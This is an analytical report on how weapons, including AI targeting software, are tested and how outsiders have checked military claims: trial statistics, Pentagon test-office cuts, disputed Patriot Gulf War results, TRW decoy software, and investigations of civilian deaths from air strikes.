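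The armed services still run the tests. For a major programme, the director approves the test plan beforehand, then reports whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A service may build a small first batch, but it cannot move to full-rate production until the secretary and the congressional defence committees have this report. The law also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to run the test, except in jobs they would do in a war. This rule would have excluded some of the contractor's help at Fort Bliss.

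An unfavorable report does not stop production, however. The secretary can still buy a weapon that the office reports is ineffective, and Congress can still fund it. In 1985 both had reasons not to, because Weinberger wanted to save $3 billion and Congress was resisting further increases in military spending. The office supplied the evidence against the gun, but it is hard to say how much difference that evidence would have made if the money had been easy to find.

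The office has good access to data and some say over which conditions the tests cover, which is more than any journalist or court can expect. It is independent of the Army officer who manages a gun, but much less independent of the secretary of defense, because its budget and staff depend on the same secretary whose weapons it judges.

### What 300 clean trials show

Even a fully independent tester can learn only so much from a limited number of trials. Suppose a weapon fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance, so the highest value they cannot reject satisfies

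(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. The table gives exact values, which differ slightly from 3/*n* when *n* is small.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

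A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need roughly 470 trials, not 300, to show a rate below 1 per cent. The rule also works for distance. If the Sergeant York had driven 300 miles without a breakdown, its testers could have concluded only that it broke down no more than about once every 100 miles. If it had driven the full 4,000 miles without a breakdown, they could have lowered that limit to about once every 1,300 miles.

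The trials have to be independent. Three hundred video frames from ten flights cover only ten sets of weather, light and terrain, so they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 per cent. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. If 300 trials run without a failure, 285 in a desert and 15 in snow, they show a failure rate below about 1 per cent in the desert but only below 18 per cent in snow. An army that quotes the combined 1 per cent figure before a winter war is misusing it, even though the arithmetic is correct.

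Testers may be unable to afford 300 live shots of an expensive missile, so they combine a few shots with simulations. The result is only as reliable as the simulation. Recognition software is easier to test, because testers can run thousands of recorded images through it in an afternoon once someone has established what each image shows.

### When the software or the enemy changes

Strictly speaking, a test without failures is evidence only about the version tested. If a developer retrains a model every month and testers want to show a failure rate below 1 per cent each time, they need about 3,600 trials a year. A sensible shortcut is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every case where their outputs differ. But if the developer keeps adjusting the software until it passes on those recordings, they are no longer a fair sample, and the testers need cases that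 the developer has never seen.

An enemy is worse than bad weather because it looks for the conditions in which the system fails. Suppose a program recognises uncovered rocket launchers almost perfectly but misses 30 per cent of those under a certain kind of netting. Testers who use no netting could easily get 300 trials without an error, but the resulting bound of 1 per cent would apply only to uncovered launchers. If the enemy then covers half its launchers, the program will miss about 15 per cent of all launchers, and the share will approach 30 per cent as more units adopt the netting. Netting over a civilian lorry might also make the program mistake it for a launcher.

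More testing before the war cannot remove this problem. Somebody has to keep sampling the system's output while it is in use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. When a weapon's software changes after its operational test, testers must check that the safety features still work, and test new behaviour as necessary. The directive does not set a required number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

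Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The reviewers include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This review is separate from the legal review that international law requires. A weapon that has already passed must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

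The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Aegis and Patriot, the systems involved in the accidents of 1988 and 2003, would probably qualify when used this way. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

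These rules largely do not cover decision-support software. If a program inside a weapon points out targets to an operator, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon and needs testing but no senior review. A platform such as Maven, however, is hard to describe as a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system itself. That would probably bring platforms like Maven under the testing rules, which would greatly increase the testers' workload.

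On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also orders reliability and security testing of AI systems, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

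The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgment and sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. That is not quite the same as requiring a human operator in the loop, though a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He would rather Congress put the human role into law.

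### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered large cuts to the test office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order cut the staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year.

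GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The lawmakers' letter gives the earlier total as 126, citing the same GAO report, but the GAO's table adds up to 89. By January the office had recovered about a quarter of the posts it lost. The land team, which would oversee any successor to the Sergeant York, had regained only one of 15.

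The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. There were about three programmes for every civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it, and about four by January. The staff who assess individual programmes told the GAO that they had taken on more work, or work in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. These staff are not neutral about their own workload, but they are best placed to know what they no longer check.

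The contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, held the central store of test data, so the office's access to it was disrupted for about two months when the contractor's work stopped. The office also lost secure rooms for classified work, which made its legal right to see data less useful. It lost its senior civilian deputies too, whose rank had put them on more equal terms with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

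Hegseth's argument has some force. The services have their own test agencies, a second layer of oversight takes time, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. But by the lawmakers' account, the Pentagon had produced no analysis by May 2026 showing that the lost work was redundant. Cancelling the Sergeant York saved as much money as the cuts are claimed to save in ten years, before adjusting for inflation, so failing to catch one bad weapon could wipe out those savings.

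Weapons that armed forces buy by faster routes may be the larger gap. The lawmakers note that only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route, the "middle tier of acquisition", were on the office's list in February 2026. Staff worried that the services could choose that route to avoid operational tests. Software that changes every month is particularly suited to fast buying but also most needs repeated testing.

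By 31 July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The public would look in these reports for the office's findings on AI systems, so anyone wanting to compare those findings with a developer's claims had to find an old copy. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts.

### What Congress might change

Congress had already tried to protect the office's funding through section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The next budget request nevertheless proposed the two-thirds cut mentioned earlier. The law lets the secretary decide how much is enough, at least until Congress votes on the money.

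In June, a Senate committee approved rules for autonomous weapons that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the senior review. The Arms Control Association adds that weapons would need manual fail-safes and would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and that the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress and could not use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. The planning rule would cover decision-support software, which the directive mostly does not, so an officer using a program like Maven would have to exercise judgment. But the testing rules NOTUS describes are for fully autonomous weapons, so nobody would have to measure how often such a program misleads the officer.

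The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had published separate versions and still disagreed on some points. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on an alternative route for testing certain programmes. None of these texts was yet law.

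## Missile-defence claims disputed by outsiders: Patriot in 1991 and the TRW software

On 30 January 1991, two weeks into the war against Iraq, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told reporters that Patriot missiles had destroyed all 33 of the Scuds they had engaged. Twenty months later, Congress's auditors found strong evidence of success in only about 9 per cent of engagements. By then Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had argued from television footage that the true rate might be zero. Later in the decade another challenge also came from outside the Pentagon's test office, when Nira Schwartz, an engineer dismissed by the defence contractor TRW, accused the company in court of faking work on software meant to distinguish warheads from decoys.

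### A success rate that kept falling

Iraq fired about 81 Scuds, nearly all at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Patriots engaged between 44 and 47 of them, depending on the count. "Engaged" means only that a battery fired at the missile. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) collected the official statements for a House subcommittee. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) traced the Army's later revisions for an American Physical Society panel.

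| Date | Claimed success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 33 of 33 | "Destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42 | "Intercepted", which President Bush said did not always mean total destruction |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 (96%) | "Successfully intercepted" |
| May 1991 | 69% | A report in July counted warheads killed or diverted |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Warhead destroyed, disabled or pushed outside the protected area |
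| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel (59% overall) | Warhead killed, diverted or reduced to a weak explosion |
| April 1992, high confidence only | 25% | Warhead destroyed or disabled |

Early briefings used "intercepted" loosely. On 26 January an officer in Riyadh counted a Scud as intercepted although its warhead had fallen to the ground and exploded, killing one person. He said that 16 of the 18 interceptions over Saudi Arabia so far had completely destroyed the Scud. Four days later Schwarzkopf described all 33 as destroyed. Army officials told Davis that an Israeli assessment was much stricter and treated any explosion on the ground as a failure (*Operation Desert Storm*, GAO testimony, 1992).

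A rate per engagement also leaves out any Scud that a battery should have fired at but never tracked. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to a software fault that made tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the battery was looking for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy.

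### What the Army had to go on

Patriot crews had reasons to think they were succeeding. A Patriot explodes near its target instead of striking it, and destroys itself if it finds no target, so a missile that worked as designed produced a flash in the sky either way. The operator's screen then showed a "probable kill" if the missile had detonated about when and where the computer expected. According to the Patriot office's chief engineer, the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead.

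The Patriot batteries normally ran without data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they might cause malfunctions. After the war, a small team from the Patriot Program Office and related Army offices had to reconstruct the results, with help from Raytheon, which made the missile. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for this analysis.

Davis described the two main sources. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which Patriot operators had sometimes reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer who kept it said he had meant only to follow events, not to analyse performance. The other was a draft report by a single engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached impact sites days or weeks after the missiles fell, when people had often filled in the craters. The report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements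 and counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless somebody had found damage on the ground, even where nobody had looked. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

Hildreth found only one claimed kill with credible evidence at every step from launch to destruction. He also objected that the Army's scoring had no category for "unknown". He cited the Vincennes, whose data tapes had contradicted its crew's account, as a warning against relying on memory.

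At a hearing on 7 April 1992, the Army announced that it had redone the study since the subcommittee's investigation began, dropping the spreadsheet and lowering its figures. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed the engagements in which the Army had high confidence, about 11 of 44. Four had strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing debris after an interception. For the other seven, the evidence included tracking data that placed a Patriot near the Scud, which does not prove that the Patriot damaged it.

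The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* argues that "a strong case can be made" that Patriots hit only 9 per cent of the warheads. That figure comes from the four cases out of 44 in which strong evidence of a hit survived, so the real success rate could have been higher. The Army had treated a lack of reported damage as proof of success. The committee came close to the opposite mistake, counting every case without strong evidence as a failure. GAO concluded more cautiously that nobody had collected the data needed to say how well Patriot had done.

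### Measuring misses on television

However, news crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from hotel roofs. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, Postol (1992) told the hearing that most of the misses were so large that even press video could reveal them. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, written with his MIT colleague George Lewis (Lewis and Postol, 1993), sets out the method in full.

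A Patriot warhead throws out about a thousand pellets. Beyond 5 to 10 metres, it becomes increasingly unlikely that even one will hit. At the height of a typical interception, a Scud fell at about 2 kilometres per second, and the cameras took 30 frames per second, so it moved about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol used this jump as their ruler. They found the first frame that showed the Patriot's fireball and measured how many jumps, *N*, separated it from the Scud. The Patriot must have exploded after the previous frame, so the Scud had moved by at most one jump, *J*, since the explosion. For a nearly head-on encounter, it follows that

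true miss distance ≥ (*N* − 1) × *J*.

They called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was at least 3, which puts the Patriot at least 140 metres from the Scud. The choice of 3 hardly mattered, because in every attempt the fireball either covered the Scud or was at least three jumps away.

Of 32 attempts against up to 17 Scuds, they classed 24 as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they checked whether a fast object came out on the same path and whether a flash followed on the ground. They judged another 12 engagements from flashes, damage reports and launch times. In all, they counted 28 failures, one doubtful case and no destroyed warheads.

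Postol also gave the hearing a calculation of the odds. Crews had fired about three Patriots at each Scud. If 80 per cent of Scuds were hit by at least one of the three, each Patriot must have had a probability of success of

1 − 0.2^(1/3) ≈ 0.42.

At that rate, the odds against filming 25 misses and one hit would be more than 60,000 to 1. The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and that the videos were a random sample, although clouds hid part of the war from the cameras. The videos are much weaker evidence against a modest success rate. If Patriot had stopped 40 per cent of Scuds, the odds against the same result would be only about 17 to 1.

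### Frame rates, camera angles and flashes

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that university, industry and government experts thought the videos could not support such conclusions. Test ranges film Patriots at 120 to 250 frames per second. A single camera cannot measure depth, and the broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO accepted these objections without doing its own technical review of the videos. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who presented charts and tapes prepared by Raytheon at the hearing, added that a successful Patriot would always seem to explode behind its target, because the Scud would have moved before the next frame.

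Sullivan and colleagues agreed that commercial video cannot measure a miss distance to within a few metres, but that precision is unnecessary if the Patriot missed by hundreds of metres. The three-jump rule already allows for the delay that Zimmerman described. A flat image can make two objects look closer together than they are, but not further apart. The jumps shrink if a Scud is falling towards the camera, but the fireball of a Patriot close enough to kill the Scud would still cover it on the screen. As for splicing, Lewis and Postol had used unedited tapes wherever they could.

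The argument about what counts as a kill is harder to settle. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), Stein and Kantelis, both Raytheon employees, and Zimmerman sorted the 29 engagements by what they considered the best reason for calling each a failure. They accepted the eight with extensive ground damage. Four more depended on clear misses, and they dismissed the other 17 as ambiguous, including 12 that they said depended on flashes. They argued that a Patriot could disable a warhead without knocking it off course, and that the warhead might then flash on impact without exploding. Under the criteria they were disputing, they said, Patriot could hardly ever have scored a success unless it made a Scud disintegrate.

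Sullivan and colleagues thought the flashes came from explosions. The flashes lasted about a tenth of a second, as one would expect from burning aluminium in the Scud's explosive, and the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army counted a dud only if the debris was intact enough to confirm it, and that an unexploded missile hitting the ground releases about 2,300 million joules, twice the energy of the explosive. Most Scuds broke up on the way down, which weakens this comparison. A detached 300-kilogram warhead has about a sixth of the mass of an empty missile, and so about a sixth of its energy at the same speed. But Stein and colleagues also cited tests in which far smaller objects flashed brightly on impact.

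Sullivan and colleagues appear to have misclassified two of the 12 "flash" cases by listing them among the engagements in which every filmed attempt was a clear miss. Moving them leaves 14 failures that rest on ground damage or clear misses, which is compatible with the Army's final score, since that allowed for 18 failures in 44 engagements. If the flashes count, Lewis and Postol have at least 19 well-supported failures, more than the Army admitted for the whole war. The case against the Army's total therefore depends on at least some of the disputed evidence, chiefly the flashes, being sound.

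Other evidence makes a success rate near 59 per cent hard to believe. Moshe Arens, then Israel's defence minister, and Dan Shomron, then its chief of staff, said after the war that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Postol had earlier found that damage in Israel did not fall after the Patriots arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. Zimmerman told The Christian Science Monitor (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992) that there was still a common-sense case for modest success there, because the Scuds did less damage than expected from their record.

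Showing that the rate was exactly zero is much harder. Stein and colleagues say that in two engagements that looked like clear misses on film, searchers recovered Scud debris that had holes made by Patriot fragments or contained pieces of a Patriot. They suggest that the missiles may have met at an angle, which would make the head-on calculation unreliable. Outsiders could not match the debris to the footage because the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still secret in 1999. Sullivan and colleagues asked the Army to release the scores. They had not measured the tapes themselves, but thought it extremely unlikely that a new analysis would overturn the finding of very poor performance.

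### TRW's software and the missing seconds

Scuds that broke up in flight accidentally confused Patriot, and at least 45 per cent of the Patriots fired in the 1991 war went after debris or false targets. A long-range missile can also release decoys, and in space, with no air to slow it, a light decoy keeps pace with a heavy warhead. In the 1990s Boeing was developing a "kill vehicle" to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and TRW wrote the software that was supposed to tell warheads from decoys.

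Schwartz's lawsuit accused TRW of faking work on the project to promote its product. The case number dates the suit to 1996, but much of the dispute later centred on a flight test in June 1997. Boeing and TRW reported that the test had met its main objectives, apart from some sensor abnormalities. In February 2002, GAO published two reports under the main title *Missile Defense*, one on the test and its limitations and the other on Schwartz's allegations.

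The sensor had not cooled properly, yet the contractors called its performance excellent. Fox News' *GAO* reports that the contractors analysed only about 12 of more than 60 seconds of data. They left out data from towards the end of the flight, when the software began to mistake a decoy for the warhead.

Analysts may have good reasons to discard data from a faulty sensor, but they should choose the rule for doing so before they see which answers it removes, and they should report the result with and without the discarded data. Data from the end of the flight are particularly important. If software picks the right object for 50 seconds and the wrong one for the last 10, it has been right 83 per cent of the time, but a real interceptor might be steering towards a decoy.

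The Pentagon's missile-defence agency used a review by a team of engineers to dismiss the fraud allegations. According to Fox News, the team had not verified the contractors' data or whether the software could tell a warhead from a decoy. A stronger review would have run the software on the whole raw recording and scored its output against the known identity of each object.

GAO found no fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reports that GAO concluded the contractors' reports, taken together, did tell the Pentagon about the test's results and limitations, but criticised their vague and favourable wording. This is a weaker finding than Schwartz wanted, and it does not show that the software worked. A contractor can disclose every fault across several reports and still leave readers remembering the word "excellent". The Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's findings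 irrelevant because the government had since chosen another design. Boeing had picked Raytheon's kill vehicle in 1998.

### A suit on the government's behalf

Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. The Justice Department can join such suits, but it decided not to join hers. *U.S. ex rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc* (2000), a ruling by a federal court in California, lists Boeing North America and Nichols Research Corporation as defendants alongside TRW.

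The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, asking a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A case may collapse without that evidence. In February 2003 Congressman Howard Berman's office announced that he and Senator Grassley had written to the attorney general about Schwartz's case, warning against misuse of the privilege (*Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). The two had sponsored the amendments to the act under which she was suing. The suit does not appear to have produced a verdict on whether TRW's claims were true.

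Schwartz also sued Raytheon, alleging that it had falsely claimed to meet the terms of a defence contract. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) because the government had determined that the suit threatened the protection of military information. The act treats the government as the victim of the fraud, which makes sense if a supplier has deceived an unwilling buyer but works less well if the officials who accepted the claim would be embarrassed to learn that it was false, since the government can then help to end the suit.

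In 2009 the attorney general promised to use the state secrets privilege more narrowly, and to refer credible claims of wrongdoing to an inspector general if secrecy had ended the case. Some years later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* that it knew of no case in which the department had narrowed its claim in this way. A referral would at least put the question before someone with access to the secret data, although the person who raised it might never learn the answer.

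### What each challenger could reach

Postol could study news footage without anyone's permission, and his critics could examine the same tapes, so the two sides could argue in detail about individual Scuds. But he was lucky that Iraq fired at cities full of journalists and that the misses were large enough to see. There is no such footage of a test in space, and a camera could not have shown which seconds of data TRW's analysts had left out. Someone inside the company, like Schwartz, could know about such choices, but she could not give the public the raw data to check her account.

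Congress could demand both sides' records. Its investigators read the Army's classified files, and the Army withdrew its first study once they began asking questions. But the investigators could not recover radar data that no battery had recorded, and the public got their conclusions without most of the evidence. On TRW, GAO reported more than four years after the flight test, too late to affect the choice of kill vehicle. Congress also chooses what to investigate. Under the False Claims Act, a private person could demand an answer in court whether or not Congress was interested. But the Act covers false claims for public money, so it would not have helped someone who simply thought a general's figure was wrong.

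Nobody established how many warheads Patriot destroyed, or whether TRW's software could reliably pick out a warhead. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a new weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to study its wartime performance. Stein and colleagues, two of whom worked for Patriot's manufacturer, disputed many of the Sullivan panel's findings but agreed almost completely with its lessons.

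## Investigators who check strike results from outside the military

Postol could check Patriot's record because television crews had filmed the interceptions. The only film of an air strike usually belongs to the force that carried it out, so outsiders have to infer what happened from the damage. They cannot tell which program or analyst proposed the target, but they can often find out what the bomb hit and who died, and compare that with the military's announcements.

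### From damage to a rate

| Evidence | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | What stood there, whose bomb fell, whether fighters left weapons or papers | Investigators may have to wait until the fighting ends |
| Interviews | Who died, who lived there, where fighters had been | Witnesses may fear admitting a link with the enemy |
| Satellite images | Where the damage is and roughly when it happened | A demolition can look like an air strike |
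| Video | The impact or the rescue | Clips are short and do not show people indoors |
| Official logs | Which air force struck, and when | Logs can omit strikes or misplace them |

Airwars collects allegations of civilian harm from local news, social media and other groups, and compares them with military statements. It grades an allegation as "fair" if two or more credible sources made it and a military action nearby is likely or confirmed. The resulting list can't be used to calculate the share of strikes that cause harm, because few people report a strike that killed only fighters. That calculation requires a list of every strike in an area, including the ones that went as planned.

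### One strike in five

For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked the results of American-led coalition air strikes in three places in northern Iraq that the Islamic State (ISIS) had held during the bombing: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They marked the destruction on satellite images, went from house to house, and excluded damage from ground fighting and revenge demolitions. They also dug for bomb fragments, mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived, obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on, and checked every reported death with local officials. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan says they went with different escorts at different times, including a blacksmith and police officers, to guard against bias.

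Investigators from outside the military found 103 air strikes, of which about one in five had killed civilians. According to the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157.

The Iraqi air force had also bombed these places, so coalition analysts compared the 103 sites with their own strike log.

| Distance from a logged coalition strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
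|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 metres | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
| Up to 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| All sites | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

Thirty strikes is a small sample, and if it were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 8 to 39 per cent. Even 8 per cent is twelve times the coalition's figure.

A better objection is that the coalition's rate covered all of Iraq, including strikes in open country where few civilians live. But even if those strikes never killed a civilian and one in five strikes on towns did, the coalition's figure of one in 157 would be right only if about 3 per cent of its strikes hit towns, which is hard to believe for a campaign to retake cities. Checking the 75 deaths against those the coalition had acknowledged avoids this problem. It had acknowledged none of them, including the 21 within 50 metres of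 a strike in its own log.

The rate varied widely by place. In central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, compared with roughly eight of the other 63. Most of Shura's residents had left before the heaviest bombing. One in five is therefore not a reliable figure for the whole war, though Khan and Gopal had reasons to think it was low. They left out western Mosul, where the fighting was probably deadliest, and they could not count the children of ISIS members, whose families had fled or were in camps. Survivors had good reason to deny any link with ISIS, which could have made the figure too high. The checks with security officials, who had no obvious motive to protect ISIS families, reduce that risk.

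### Why the official rate was so low

The coalition usually rejected allegations because it had no record of a strike at that time and place. An officer told Khan and Gopal that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. But the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, while a video the coalition had published showed a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman explained a similar mismatch at the town's bridge by saying the log included only one of several strikes within an hour.

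The coalition rejected some claims of civilian harm despite evidence that was easy to find. At least 18 civilians died when aircraft bombed an electrical substation in Aden in April 2015. The coalition reported "insufficient evidence" of civilian harm, although YouTube videos showed wounded children.

Khan and Gopal also tried to work out what each deadly strike had been aimed at. About a third had hit near an ISIS target, but in about half they could find no such target nearby. One in five strikes was deadly, so if they were right, no more than about 90 per cent of all strikes in these places hit valid targets. The share could be lower, because this calculation leaves out mistaken strikes that killed nobody.

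A target that investigators can't find may have been there before the strike. An informant in Qaiyara told them he had reported an ISIS mortar under some trees. ISIS moved the mortar before the coalition struck, and the bombs killed five members of a family. Investigators who arrive months later may be unable to tell a false report from one that was true when made but out of date by the time of the strike.

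The case of Basim Razzo shows more of the process, because Khan and Gopal obtained part of the military's file. In September 2015 the coalition bombed his house and his brother's in Mosul, killing four people. It had mistaken the houses for an ISIS headquarters, apparently because a source confused them with a compound next door that ISIS had once occupied. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. The analysts saw men opening a gate, but no weapons and no women or children outdoors, and they treated all of this as consistent with a headquarters. The footage was at least as consistent with a family staying indoors in the heat, in a city where women avoided the religious police, so it was no reason to become more confident that the houses were a headquarters.

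### What the internal files recorded

Khan later used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times published her analysis in December 2021, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces it. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Across the 1,311 cases, its investigators had visited one site and had interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two.

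According to the military's records, misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of cases. At the sites The Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The two figures cover different sets of cases, and reporters could examine only places where they found the impact site and people who had been there. But one would expect the military to undercount misidentifications, because if reviewers have only aerial video, a civilian who looked like a fighter before the strike will probably still look like one afterwards. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, predicted this undercount in a 2018 study because so few troops were on the ground.

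Reviewing strike footage again can reveal mistakes. Before a strike in Ramadi in 2015, operators watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Analysts who later reviewed the footage on a large high-definition screen saw that the object was a child.

Rushed decisions explain only some of the mistakes. In the cases The Times visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. Airwars describes a declassified case from Raqqa in which the coalition watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.

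Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told The Times that investigators may be unable to visit sites in hostile territory and that enemies hide among civilians. He also accepted that confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for an existing belief, was "a real concern".

### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and the missing record

The files that Khan obtained cover deaths but not the tools that led to them. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of such assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. This omission mattered in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

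On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed al-Rawi, who was standing metres away, according to his family. That month Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The Pentagon sent al-Rawi's brother a letter of condolence a year after the strike, without explaining what had happened.

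Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports on a joint investigation with The Independent. A Central Command spokesperson first told them that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second statement makes the first very weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because if nobody records the use of AI, an investigation will find no indication of it either way. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes an expert who said the answer raised "every red flag I can think of".

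Prospect wrongly reported that Airwars had confirmed the use of AI in this strike, but Moore was speaking of the night's targets in general. Airwars's incident file quotes an unnamed official saying that the aircraft also hit a few "dynamic" targets that appeared as the mission began, and these may not have gone through the same process. Most sources said al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one listed him among a militia brigade's dead, so Airwars counts him only in its maximum estimate of civilian deaths.

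An outsider can therefore show that al-Rawi died in an American strike and that the Pentagon expressed condolences to his family. But without a record of what the software did, the outsider cannot show that a program marked the car, that its label was wrong, or that an operator failed to check it. Al-Rawi may have been too close to a car that was a valid target, the intelligence may have been bad, or there may have been a secondary explosion, which US forces blamed for some of the damage in the area. Maven's low accuracy in bad conditions, which Airwars says include desert terrain like western Iraq, makes a software error more plausible, but a general error rate can't show whether one occurred in this strike.

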